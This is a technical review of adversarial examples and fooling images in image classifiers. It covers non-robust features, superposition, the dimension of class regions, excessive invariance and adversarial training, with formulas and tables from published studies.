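In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed small perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. He trained a target network $f$ and ten further networks $f_i$ that differed from it only in their random starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss of $f$ on the wrong class $t$. Nakkiran's attack lowers

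$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big],$$

so it looks for an image that $f$ assigns to $t$ while the other ten still assign it to the true class $y$. He tested the result on freshly trained networks, then repeated the fixed-rule relabelling experiment. The last two columns below give the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the new network assigned to their true class and to the next class on the list, which is what the visible content teaches.

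| Attack and budget | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network with the same label | True class after relabelled training | Next class after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

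The new perturbations fool $f$ almost every time, but a network trained on them learns only the visible content. So some of a network's errors on images close to real ones don't depend on shared features. The perturbations may still contain patterns of the target class, since the second term of the loss can add faint patterns of the true class that could mask those of the target class in training. Either way, the result implies that whatever fools $f$ is mostly specific to $f$.

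Nakkiran also produced small-perturbation errors in data with no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black and white coded as −1 and 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 that fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, gave almost every test image a different label after a perturbation of 0.01 per pixel. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. Fitting isolated wrong labels seems to make the network's output change very steeply.

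Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the other faults won't eliminate adversarial examples. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the link between transfer and learning, since they don't fool other models and a model trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Small-perturbation adversarial examples therefore have at least two causes, and standard attacks mostly find the kind that transfers.

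### Usefulness outside supervised learning

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They trained networks on the filtered datasets with three *self-supervised* methods, which learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features, using the same dataset's labels, and tested it on ordinary images.

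Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods, including supervised learning, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and compared these features to a *backdoor*, a meaningless pattern planted in training images that makes a network output a chosen label.

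The comparison with backdoors goes too far in one respect, because an attacker plants a backdoor, whereas non-robust features predict labels in unaltered photographs. A less dramatic explanation for the low ratios is that a method that fills in patches or removes noise can do well by capturing what dominates the picture, and may discard a faint pattern that would help predict labels.

Their transfer results are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. A simpler contrastive attack lowered accuracy to 33.20%, so the separation isn't absolute. But if the patterns were as broadly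 informative as edges or colours, changing the training method should matter less. The patterns carry information about labels, and how much a network depends on them varies with how it was trained.

### Extending the account to fooling images

Ilyas's definitions don't by themselves imply anything about fooling images. Usefulness and robustness are both averages over real images, and robustness allows only small perturbations, so a feature's value on static affects neither. Nakkiran made the related objection that for every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data, for example by reversing its sign everywhere else. The account can predict confident labels for meaningless inputs only with an added assumption about how features behave away from the data.

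Linear features can cause both fooling images and small-perturbation adversarial examples. In the example with 1,000 weakly predictive values, the logarithm of the odds between the classes is 0.2 times the sum of the values. A blank input, where every value is 0, gets 50% confidence. Raising every value to 0.023 gives 99% confidence, although the input is still almost blank and real examples contain noise more than 40 times as strong. In this model, the same feature that makes real examples fragile also produces a confident label for an input that resembles neither class.

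The 99% is the correct probability if the input must belong to one of the two classes. The mistake is applying that assumption to an almost blank input. Non-robust features make confident errors easier to reach from a blank or noisy input, but fooling images don't require them. Tanay and Griffin's classifier uses only a robust feature and can still classify noise with near certainty.

The last row of the table of filtered datasets comes closest to a test on real images. Ilyas and colleagues started from noise and matched the last hidden layer of an ordinary network to its response to a photograph. The logits depend only on that layer, so the network gives a closely matched image about the same label probabilities as the photograph. The resulting images don't look like the photographs. If the matches were close, many of these images would meet the definition of a fooling image.

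A network trained only on these pictures classified 45.60% of real test images correctly, against 10% expected by chance. Training on unrecognizable images can therefore help a network classify photographs. Training on pictures built from photographs gave a much higher accuracy of 87.68%. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the large difference between the noise-like training images and the test photographs.

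Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with self-supervised networks. They built noise-like pictures to match a contrastive network's response to real photographs, then trained new networks on those pictures. Accuracy was 60.02% when the new network also learned contrastively, but 18.71% when it learned from labels. What a network learns from such pictures therefore depends heavily on the method used to make them and the method used to learn from them.

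### Training on perturbed noise

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) analysed the most direct version of the experiment in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They gave each uniform-noise image a random target label, perturbed the image towards that label and trained a new network on the results. They report that the new network predicts accurately on natural data, although it saw no natural images during training.

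Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer and training examples that are nearly at right angles to one another. Such a network ends up with a linear decision boundary, so it classifies $z$ by the sign of $w\cdot z$, where

$$w=\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k$$

is a weighted sum of the training images with positive weights $\lambda_k$. The best perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ towards a target label $t_n$ is $\varepsilon t_n w/\|w\|$. Suppose the new network trains on noise images $X_n$ with this perturbation added. If its training set meets the same condition, its boundary has the same form with new weights $\lambda'_n$, and its decision on $z$ depends on the sign of

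$$\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\,X_n\cdot z\;+\;\varepsilon\Big(\sum_n\lambda'_n\Big)\frac{w\cdot z}{\|w\|}.$$

The second term is always proportional to $w\cdot z$ because $t_n$ appears twice and $t_n^2=1$. The first term has random signs, so with $N$ noise images it typically grows like $\sqrt N$, while the second grows like $N$. Given enough images, the new network therefore mostly agrees with the original one. Aligned perturbations are stronger than noise for the same reason, except that their effects add up over pixels instead of training images. The condition on right angles limits how large $N$ and $\varepsilon$ can be.

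In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki removed the condition on the training data but required very wide networks. They also proved that a new network trained on the perturbations alone, with no photograph or noise underneath, agrees with the original on inputs far enough from the decision boundary. The theorem requires perturbations comparable in length to the input, and in that respect it fits fooling images better than small changes to photographs. It also relies on wide networks behaving almost linearly around their starting weights, so it doesn't help decide between the features and linearity accounts.

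These results show that inputs without an object can carry class information, but not that this information is non-robust, a question Kumano and colleagues explicitly leave open. The loophole that Goh found applies fully to noise, because no visible object conflicts with the new label. Engstrom and colleagues made the same point about data with no features, where even a small perturbation can encode robust features.

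This matters in the toy model with leftover weights. When noise is perturbed along that classifier's full gradient, the perturbation includes its one useful weight as well as the 1,000 useless ones. A new classifier trained on the perturbed noise learns the useful weight too and classifies clean data correctly, even though leftover weights caused the original classifier's small-perturbation errors. Training on perturbed photographs under the fixed rule fails in this model, so success with noise is weaker evidence for non-robust features than Ilyas's 43.7%.

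A more direct test would use the robust dataset. If non-robust features cause both failures, networks trained on this dataset should be more resistant to small perturbations, and it should also be harder to generate fooling images for them from noise. The accuracies above measure only resistance to small perturbations.

### Transfer as indirect evidence

Engstrom and colleagues link transfer to features that networks share. If fooling images also use features that many networks learn from the data, they should transfer too. Nguyen and colleagues' images transferred far more often than chance, though less often between different architectures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) attributes the transfer of adversarial examples in general to features that reliably predict labels in real data.

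This evidence is weak for fooling images. Nguyen's transfer figures come from CPPN images, some of which contain visible parts of an object, such as the stitching on a baseball. A second network could respond to the stitching because it is a robust feature that people also use. The figures therefore can't show that non-robust features make fooling images transfer.

Nakkiran's method could help separate shared causes from network-specific ones. Starting from noise, an attacker could raise one network's confidence while keeping the confidence of ten others low. If the static still fooled the first network but no new ones, fooling images would have network-specific causes as well. Training one network on this static and another on ordinary fooling static would then show whether only the kind that transfers helps a network classify photographs.

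### Features stored in overlapping directions

A more recent proposal attributes small-perturbation errors to how a network stores features. A hidden layer with 100 units has only 100 perpendicular directions, but it can represent 1,000 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Reading one feature then picks up a little of every other feature. This *interference* does little harm if each real image contains only a few of the features.

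Suppose each pair of feature directions overlaps by 0.1, with varying signs. A lion photograph activates the "lion" feature and five others, all at strength 1. The five others typically change the "lion" reading by only about 0.2, because their contributions partly cancel. An attacker who can change each of the other 999 features by just 0.02, choosing the signs that lower the "lion" reading most, reduces it by $999\times0.02\times0.1\approx2$, from 1 to about −1.

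The same arithmetic predicts confident labels for inputs that contain no object. If we start with a blank image, in which no feature is active, and activate each of the 999 features other than "lion" at 0.05 with favourable signs, the "lion" reading rises to 5, five times its value for a real lion. With random signs, the reading changes by only about 0.16, which fits the finding that optimized noise fools networks much more reliably than random noise. Both errors would disappear if the network had 1,000 perpendicular directions, because the features would no longer overlap, so superposition passes the simple-model test.

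In this account, the pattern that produces "lion" can consist of weak traces of features unrelated to lions, whose directions happen to overlap with the "lion" direction in one network. This fits Nakkiran's perturbations well, because they don't transfer. It fits the relabelling experiments only if networks trained on similar data also arrange their features in similar ways, so that a pattern of interference in one network has a similar effect in another.

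*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they stored more features per dimension. It suggested that superposition might also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, but made no firm claim about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition may be a major contributor to adversarial examples or even their primary cause. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet-18, a network for real images, they have evidence only that adversarial training affects superposition, so the training might reduce superposition as a side effect while making the network robust in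 some other way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also studies the connection, using synthetic models and public datasets.

Superposition can't be the only cause of either failure. Linear softmax classifiers have no hidden layer to store overlapping features in, yet small perturbations fool them and they often label plain noise with more than 50% confidence. If interference between these features causes both failures in deep networks, then adversarial training, which reduces superposition in ResNet-18, should also make it harder to raise the network's confidence on noise.

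## The size and dimension of class regions

A *class region* is the set of all images that a network assigns to a class above a stated confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that each class region is far larger than the part of image space that real examples of the class occupy. Interference, leftover weights and a steep linear score all explain why certain directions lead to a wrong label, but this explanation doesn't depend on any particular direction.

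### More room than the examples need

The networks that Nguyen and colleagues attacked are *discriminative*, meaning they learn only the probability of each label given an image. Training puts boundaries between the classes, but nothing in the loss stops a class region from extending far beyond the training examples. An image deep inside the region can therefore get a near-certain label without resembling any real member of the class. On this account, a small perturbation works because it moves a photograph across a nearby boundary.

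Fooling images require large class regions, while small-perturbation adversarial examples require class boundaries that pass close to real images. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for half-black, half-white images has only the first property, since its two enormous regions meet far from any real image.

Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that their CPPN search did unusually badly on ImageNet's many dog and cat classes, and they offered two possible explanations. The network may overfit these classes less because it saw so many pictures of dogs and cats. Or the region of high-confidence images for each breed may be small, because softmax gives high confidence only when an image scores high for one breed and low for all the similar ones.

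In *Fitted Learning*, Kardan and Stanley (2016) tried to make the regions fit the data more tightly. They gave each class $\omega$ output units instead of one and trained each unit of the correct class towards $1/\omega$. At test time, they multiplied a class's outputs together and scaled the product by $\omega^\omega$. With two units, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 1, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.36. The units should agree near the training data, where they are trained to, and disagree elsewhere. Kardan and Stanley report that this reduced fooling on MNIST.

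A region's size is also a poor guide to how close it is to other images. The fraction of possible images that a region contains equals the fraction of uniform noise images that fall inside it. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight vector of length 1, and a region begins four standard deviations above the average score of noise. Only 0.003% of noise images fall in this region. But the scores' standard deviation is only 0.29, so a typical noise image needs to move 1.15 to enter the region, while two random noise images of CIFAR-10's size are about 22.6 apart. Similarly, plain noise never fell inside the "truck" region of Goodfellow's CIFAR-10 network, but one gradient step always reached it.

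### Measuring a region from noise

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to connect size and closeness in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define the region of class $c$, which they call its *perceptual manifold*, as

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p_c(x)>p_0\},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. Their hypothesis is that these regions extend in so many directions that they pass close to every image, including real photographs of other classes. If so, a small perturbation can reach a wrong class from anywhere, and most of what the region contains is meaningless to people.

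The procedure for sampling a region starts from uniform noise, takes a gradient step that raises the log-probability of the class, clips the pixels to the allowed range, and repeats both steps until confidence passes $p_0$. For an ordinary network, each sample is in effect a fooling image, although the confidence threshold is lower than 99%.

They then estimate the number of dimensions in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

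$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18=2$ rather than 3, because one direction has most of the variance.

The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14% farther in 500, so nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and with too few, the method underestimates the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their high estimates as lower bounds.

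| Model and target | Pixel values | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, class region | Neighbour estimate, natural images | Neighbour estimate, class region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, scene descriptions | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
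| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not estimated | not estimated |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues replaced the confidence threshold with a requirement that the image and caption have a similarity of at least 0.6. Real photographs reach only about 0.3 for a simple caption, and white noise about 0.25, so the resulting regions exclude ordinary photographs of cats. The string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" produced a region of the same dimension as the scene descriptions, so the high dimensions for CLIP can't reflect anything it learned about scenes such as bedrooms.

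### Eighteen networks compared

If high-dimensional regions cause small-perturbation errors, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy. The perturbations had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the neighbour estimate fell to about 150. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

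They also measured how far the search moved each noise image before it reached 90% confidence. The average squared L2 distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. In more robust networks, noise therefore has to change much more before it gets a confident label.

An appendix to the paper provides the most direct evidence that the two failures vary together. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the "truck" region from real images of other classes and compared the distances with those from noise. The two distances were strongly correlated across the networks, so a network that needed a large change before it confidently labeled noise "truck" also tended to need a large change to mislabel a real image that way. The distance from real images was always slightly shorter.

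This is the comparison test set out at the start, with distance as the measure of vulnerability, and the networks broadly pass it. But at the robust end the distances are far too large to concern small perturbations. If every one of the 3,072 pixel values changes by 8/255, the squared distance is

$$3072\times\left(\frac{8}{255}\right)^2\approx3.$$

Two unrelated noise images are an average squared distance of 512 apart, so a search that covers a squared distance of 600 has replaced the picture. A sensible classifier should require large changes before its label switches from cat to truck. The correlation therefore covers both small perturbations and complete replacements of the image, and only the most fragile networks provide direct information about small perturbations.

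As robust accuracy rose, the pictures found by the search also changed, from fooling images to recognizable animals for some classes. An ordinary network produced noise for every class, and so did a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, whose class regions had participation ratios from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog". A network with 60.04% robust accuracy produced recognizable dogs and horses, from regions with ratios of 307 and 289. The clearest examples came from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, which produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer from regions with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

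For two of the robust networks, the search never reached 90% for one class ("dog" in one network and "horse" in the other). The researchers also left out networks that hide their gradients, because sampling those would have taken much more computation.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal step, from many dimensions to short distances, with a toy model. They replace the class region with a solid ellipsoid that has $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The ellipsoid's centre and the starting image are both random points in the pixel cube. They estimate the expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid as

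$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Each of these directions contributes $1/6$, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid extends. There the image is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, so it lies outside only if that distance exceeds the radius.

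The semi-axes in the toy model come from a uniform distribution between 6 and 30, so $R\approx19.3$. With $D=3072$ and $d=20$, the first term is $3052/6\approx509$. The second is zero, because $\sqrt{20/6}\approx1.8$ is well below 19.3. This agrees with the value of about 500 given in the paper. At full dimension, the first term disappears and the second is

$$(\sqrt{512}-19.3)^2\approx(22.6-19.3)^2\approx11,$$

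whereas the paper gives about 50.

The difference comes from replacing the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius $R$. The long axes raise the root mean square, but a random image is on average equally far from the center along every axis, so it lies beyond the ends of the short ones. The squared distance to the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself is about 52, so the paper's figure of 50 is right and its formula underestimates the distance to the region.

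Squared distances of 11 and 52 are both too large to account for small-perturbation errors, which need about 3 or less. Giving the ellipsoid every available dimension reduces the squared distance about tenfold but still leaves a random image well outside that limit. The rest of the reduction has to come from longer axes. High dimension alone doesn't make a region close to everything. A ball of radius 0.01, for example, has all 3,072 dimensions but is about as far from a random image as a single point would be.

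### What the estimates measure

Strictly speaking, every non-empty region has the full $D$ dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. This is because a network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if an image is above the threshold, every sufficiently similar image is too. The participation ratio and the neighbour estimate describe how a set of samples spreads out, which depends on where the search starts and when it stops.

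The search starts from noise, which varies equally in all directions. With infinitely many samples, uniform noise of CIFAR-10's size would have a participation ratio equal to its dimension, $D = 3{,}072$. With $N$ samples, the estimate is about $D/(1+D/N)$, or 3,063 for a million, the size of Salvatore and colleagues' full CIFAR-10 sample. They measured about 3,060 for the ordinary network's regions and found that its samples have a flat frequency spectrum, like white noise. The simplest explanation is that the search barely changed the images, so they kept the dimension of the noise.

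The distance alone can greatly change the ratio. Suppose the search adds independent variation in 10 directions to uniform noise whose total variance is 256. The ratio is about 2,950 if the added variance is 3 and about 40 if it is 256, even though the network responds to the same 10 directions in both cases.

The sampling method could therefore produce the link between low dimension and long distance, so this link doesn't independently confirm the toy model. The link between participation ratio and robust accuracy has the same weakness, since robust networks need longer searches. But the fact that they need longer searches is a finding about fooling that doesn't depend on any estimate of dimension.

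The confidence threshold complicates even that finding. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images only 60–70% confidence, while ordinary networks often give at least 95%, so at a threshold of 90%, a typical photograph of a horse is outside a robust network's own "horse" region. In a two-class linear model, dividing all the weights by 5 makes the squared distance from zero-score noise to that threshold 25 times as large, without changing any labels or the robust accuracy. The distance from a real image to a confident wrong label also grows, so differences in the scale of the logits could produce part of the correlation in the appendix. A threshold set to each network's typical confidence on real images would be fairer. But rescaling can't turn noise into a recognizable horse, so the scale of the logits can't explain the whole difference.

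The dimension estimates for natural images are also not directly comparable with those for a class region, because they come from datasets of photographs. People still recognize a cat in a photograph with some static added, and static can change each pixel independently, so the set of all pictures that people would call a cat has far more than 10 or 20 dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues found that the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. This is another sign that a region with a lower ratio isn't necessarily more human-like.

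They also argue that non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, because robust networks compress their entire region rather than just ignoring certain features. But ignoring thousands of faint patterns could compress the samples in the same way, because the search would have fewer directions in which to raise the score and would have to move farther along each.

### The opposite trend in earlier work

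Two of the same researchers had measured class regions before and reported nearly the reverse. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) drew a random flat slice of $d$ dimensions through a training image from outside the target class. They searched the slice for an image that the network placed in the target class with at least 50% confidence. Two flat surfaces in $D$-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$. So if slices start to hit the class region reliably at $d = d^*$, the region's estimated dimension is $D-d^*$.

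For a good CIFAR-10 network, this gave more than 3,000 of 3,072 dimensions, close to the later figure. In these experiments, the dimension was higher in networks with more training data or wider layers, and in networks that were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions. It was lower in networks that had memorized random labels and couldn't generalize.

The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Fort and colleagues measured how easily a random slice hits the region and tested resistance to corruptions, while the later study measured the spread of samples generated from noise and tested resistance to attacks. But Fort and colleagues cite earlier findings that resistance to Gaussian noise predicts adversarial robustness. If that held for their networks, those with higher-dimensional regions would be less vulnerable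 to attacks. So lower dimension doesn't reliably indicate robustness across all kinds of networks.

The papers also report different participation ratios for natural images. For individual CIFAR-10 classes, Fort and colleagues report about 260, while the later paper reports about 10. The most robust networks have ratios of about 250, which would match natural images if the older figure were right. But Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions contain 90% of a class's variance. By the formula above, the ratio can then be at most $98/0.9^2\approx121$. The older figure must therefore come from a different calculation or a mistake, and the ratios of the most robust networks are still higher than those of natural images.

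Averaging several networks is a rough way to test the effect of shrinking class regions. Fort and colleagues found that $d^*$ grew almost in proportion to the number of networks in small ensembles, so averaging shrinks the regions. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against an average of three ImageNet networks. Median confidence was 65.2% after 4,000 generations, compared with 88.11% after 5,000 for AlexNet alone, and images for 231 of the 1,000 classes still reached at least 90%. By contrast, Goodfellow's ensemble of twelve networks gave little protection against small perturbations. Shrinking the regions this way seems to hinder fooling images more than small perturbations, but the networks and datasets differ too much for a firm conclusion.

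### Networks that ignore changes that matter

According to the region-size account, networks err by accepting too many inputs into a class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) makes this more specific by dividing errors into *sensitivity*, where a change that means nothing to people alters the output, and *invariance*, where a change that people would notice leaves the output the same. Small-perturbation adversarial examples are sensitivity errors. Many fooling images fit the description of invariance errors, since one could remove the lion from a photograph step by step without lowering the network's confidence that it shows a lion.

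Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated invariance with an invertible network, which turns an image of $d$ values into $d$ outputs and can also run backwards. The first $C$ outputs serve as the logits for $C$ classes, and the other outputs don't affect the label. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network backwards. This produced pictures that looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first, and therefore the same confidence in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's error rate was 29.5%, comparable to 30.43% for a ResNet-18. A gradient search produced pictures of the same kind for ResNet-152, with nearly matching logits.

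This construction also shows why a high dimension isn't in itself a defect. In an invertible network, the images that share a given set of logits form a surface with $d-C$ dimensions. For ten classes and images of CIFAR-10's size, that is 3,062 dimensions, whatever the network has learned. Making an invertible network robust could improve the images on these surfaces, but it wouldn't change the surfaces' dimension.

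Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label even if it uses only a few of the relevant cues. To fix this, they add a second classifier to predict the label from the unused outputs, and train the network to make that prediction impossible. This forces the cues that identify the class into the logits.

Adversarial training, which uses the worst perturbations within a budget as training examples, can make a network accept more images that don't belong to a class, at least near the data. It teaches the network to give every image within the budget the same label as the original photograph, which thickens the class region around that photograph. If the budget is too large, some of those images belong to another class. If fooling images and small-perturbation adversarial examples both came just from class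 regions being too large, protecting a network against small perturbations should instead make it accept fewer such images.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 test digits, they found a similar training digit from another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to look more like it while staying within the budget. They also edited some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

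One of the tested networks came with a proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Consistent with the proof, the network gave 96% of the automatic examples their original label. But its labels matched the human labellers' on only 63% of those examples, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label even for images in which people no longer see that digit.

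An undefended network did better on these images. Among the automatically generated examples that changed people's answers at a budget of 0.3, an undefended ResNet-18 agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Only about 20 images qualified, so the percentages are rough. In another comparison, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

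Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST allows this because its digits are tidy. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps identify an 8 in MNIST, even after a change of 0.4 per pixel, although it would be of little use for handwriting in general. A network that relies on such a feature can have high ordinary and robust accuracy. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

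None of this rules out the trend in the 18 networks, because Tramèr and colleagues studied labels close to real digits and Salvatore and colleagues studied confidence reached from noise. Tramèr and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that it is hard to find two images that people would label differently but a robust network gives nearly the same logits. The same kind of training can therefore make a network change its label too rarely near a photograph and give high confidence to fewer images far from any photograph.

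## What adversarial training fixes and what it leaves

Adversarial training targets small-perturbation errors directly and never uses fooling images, so it can serve as an intervention test for a shared cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

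Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for its loss and $S$ for the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on an image $x$ with a perturbation in $S$. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep that loss low.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The search starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the step

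$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has left the budget to its edge. The fast gradient sign method takes only one such step. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, it ended at many different perturbations but at nearly the same loss. A single run is therefore a reasonable substitute for the true maximum, at least against attackers who use gradients.

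Their best networks had a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and 46% on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure has risen a lot since then. One of the 18 networks in the comparison of class regions reaches 71.07% at the same budget, but it still misclassifies about 29% of test images under attack.

### Which images the objective covers

Every input in the min-max objective is a real image plus an allowed perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 distance of only about 3. Uniform noise $u$ is much farther from any image $x$:

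$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u-x\|_2^2=\sum_{i=1}^{3072}\left[\frac1{12}+\Big(x_i-\frac12\Big)^2\right]\ge\frac{3072}{12}=256.$$

The $1/12$ is the variance of a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The Euclidean distances are 1.7 and at least 16, so two networks could have the same adversarial loss but respond to noise in opposite ways.

The L2 gap is smaller on MNIST. A budget of 0.3 per pixel allows a squared distance of up to 71, and the squared distance between uniform noise and a black-and-white digit is about 261. But to be within the budget, all 784 noise pixels would have to be within 0.3 of the digit's corresponding pixels, and only about 30% are.

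Adversarial training can therefore affect noise only indirectly, by changing weights that also determine the response to noise. A two-class linear model shows when this works. Its inner maximum has an exact solution, and with labels of 1 and −1 the loss on one image becomes

$$\ln\Big(1+\exp\big(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\big)\Big).$$

The extra term penalizes every weight, so in the earlier example it pushes the 1,000 leftover weights towards zero, as weight decay did. Adversarial training therefore fixes both failures here, even if it only uses changes of up to 0.1.

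The classifier for half-black, half-white images gives the opposite result. Its margin is so wide that the adversarial loss is practically zero, so further adversarial training would change almost nothing. Yet it classifies most uniform noise images with near-total confidence.

Hein and colleagues' theorem on confidence along a ray also applies to adversarially trained ReLU networks, since it depends on the type of network and a mild condition on its weights. Whether adversarial training reduces fooling inside the pixel range is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what the network learns to resist small changes.

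### Thresholds on MNIST

The solution learned on MNIST turned out to be narrow. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked Mądry's network with many methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They measured size by the L-infinity norm, the L2 norm and the *L0 norm*, which counts the changed pixels. Each cell in the table below gives the median perturbation size needed to cause an error, then the robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget. The middle row is for an ordinary network that first turns every pixel black or white.

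| Network | L-infinity, budget 0.3 | L2, budget 1.5 | L0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08; 0% | 1.1; 8% | 9; 19% |
| Ordinary, black-and-white input | 0.34; 64% | 0.9; 3% | 11; 38% |
| Mądry's | 0.34; 88% | 1.4; 35% | 4; 0% |

Mądry's network needs perturbations about four times as large as the ordinary network does in the L-infinity norm, but only slightly larger ones in the L2 norm. It is the easiest of the three networks to fool when perturbations are measured by the number of pixels changed. A change that turns two pixels from black to white has an L2 norm of 1.4 and an L-infinity norm of 1, which is above the limit used in training. Rounding the pixels gives the same median L-infinity resistance without adversarial training.

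In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) examined how the network achieves this. In its first layer, 29 of the 32 filters are approximately zero. The other three each have a single nonzero weight, so the layer only scales each pixel and applies a threshold. With an illustrative weight of 1.34 and a bias of −0.4, a filter outputs zero for any pixel value below about 0.3, so an attacker who raises a black pixel by almost 0.3 doesn't change that filter's output.

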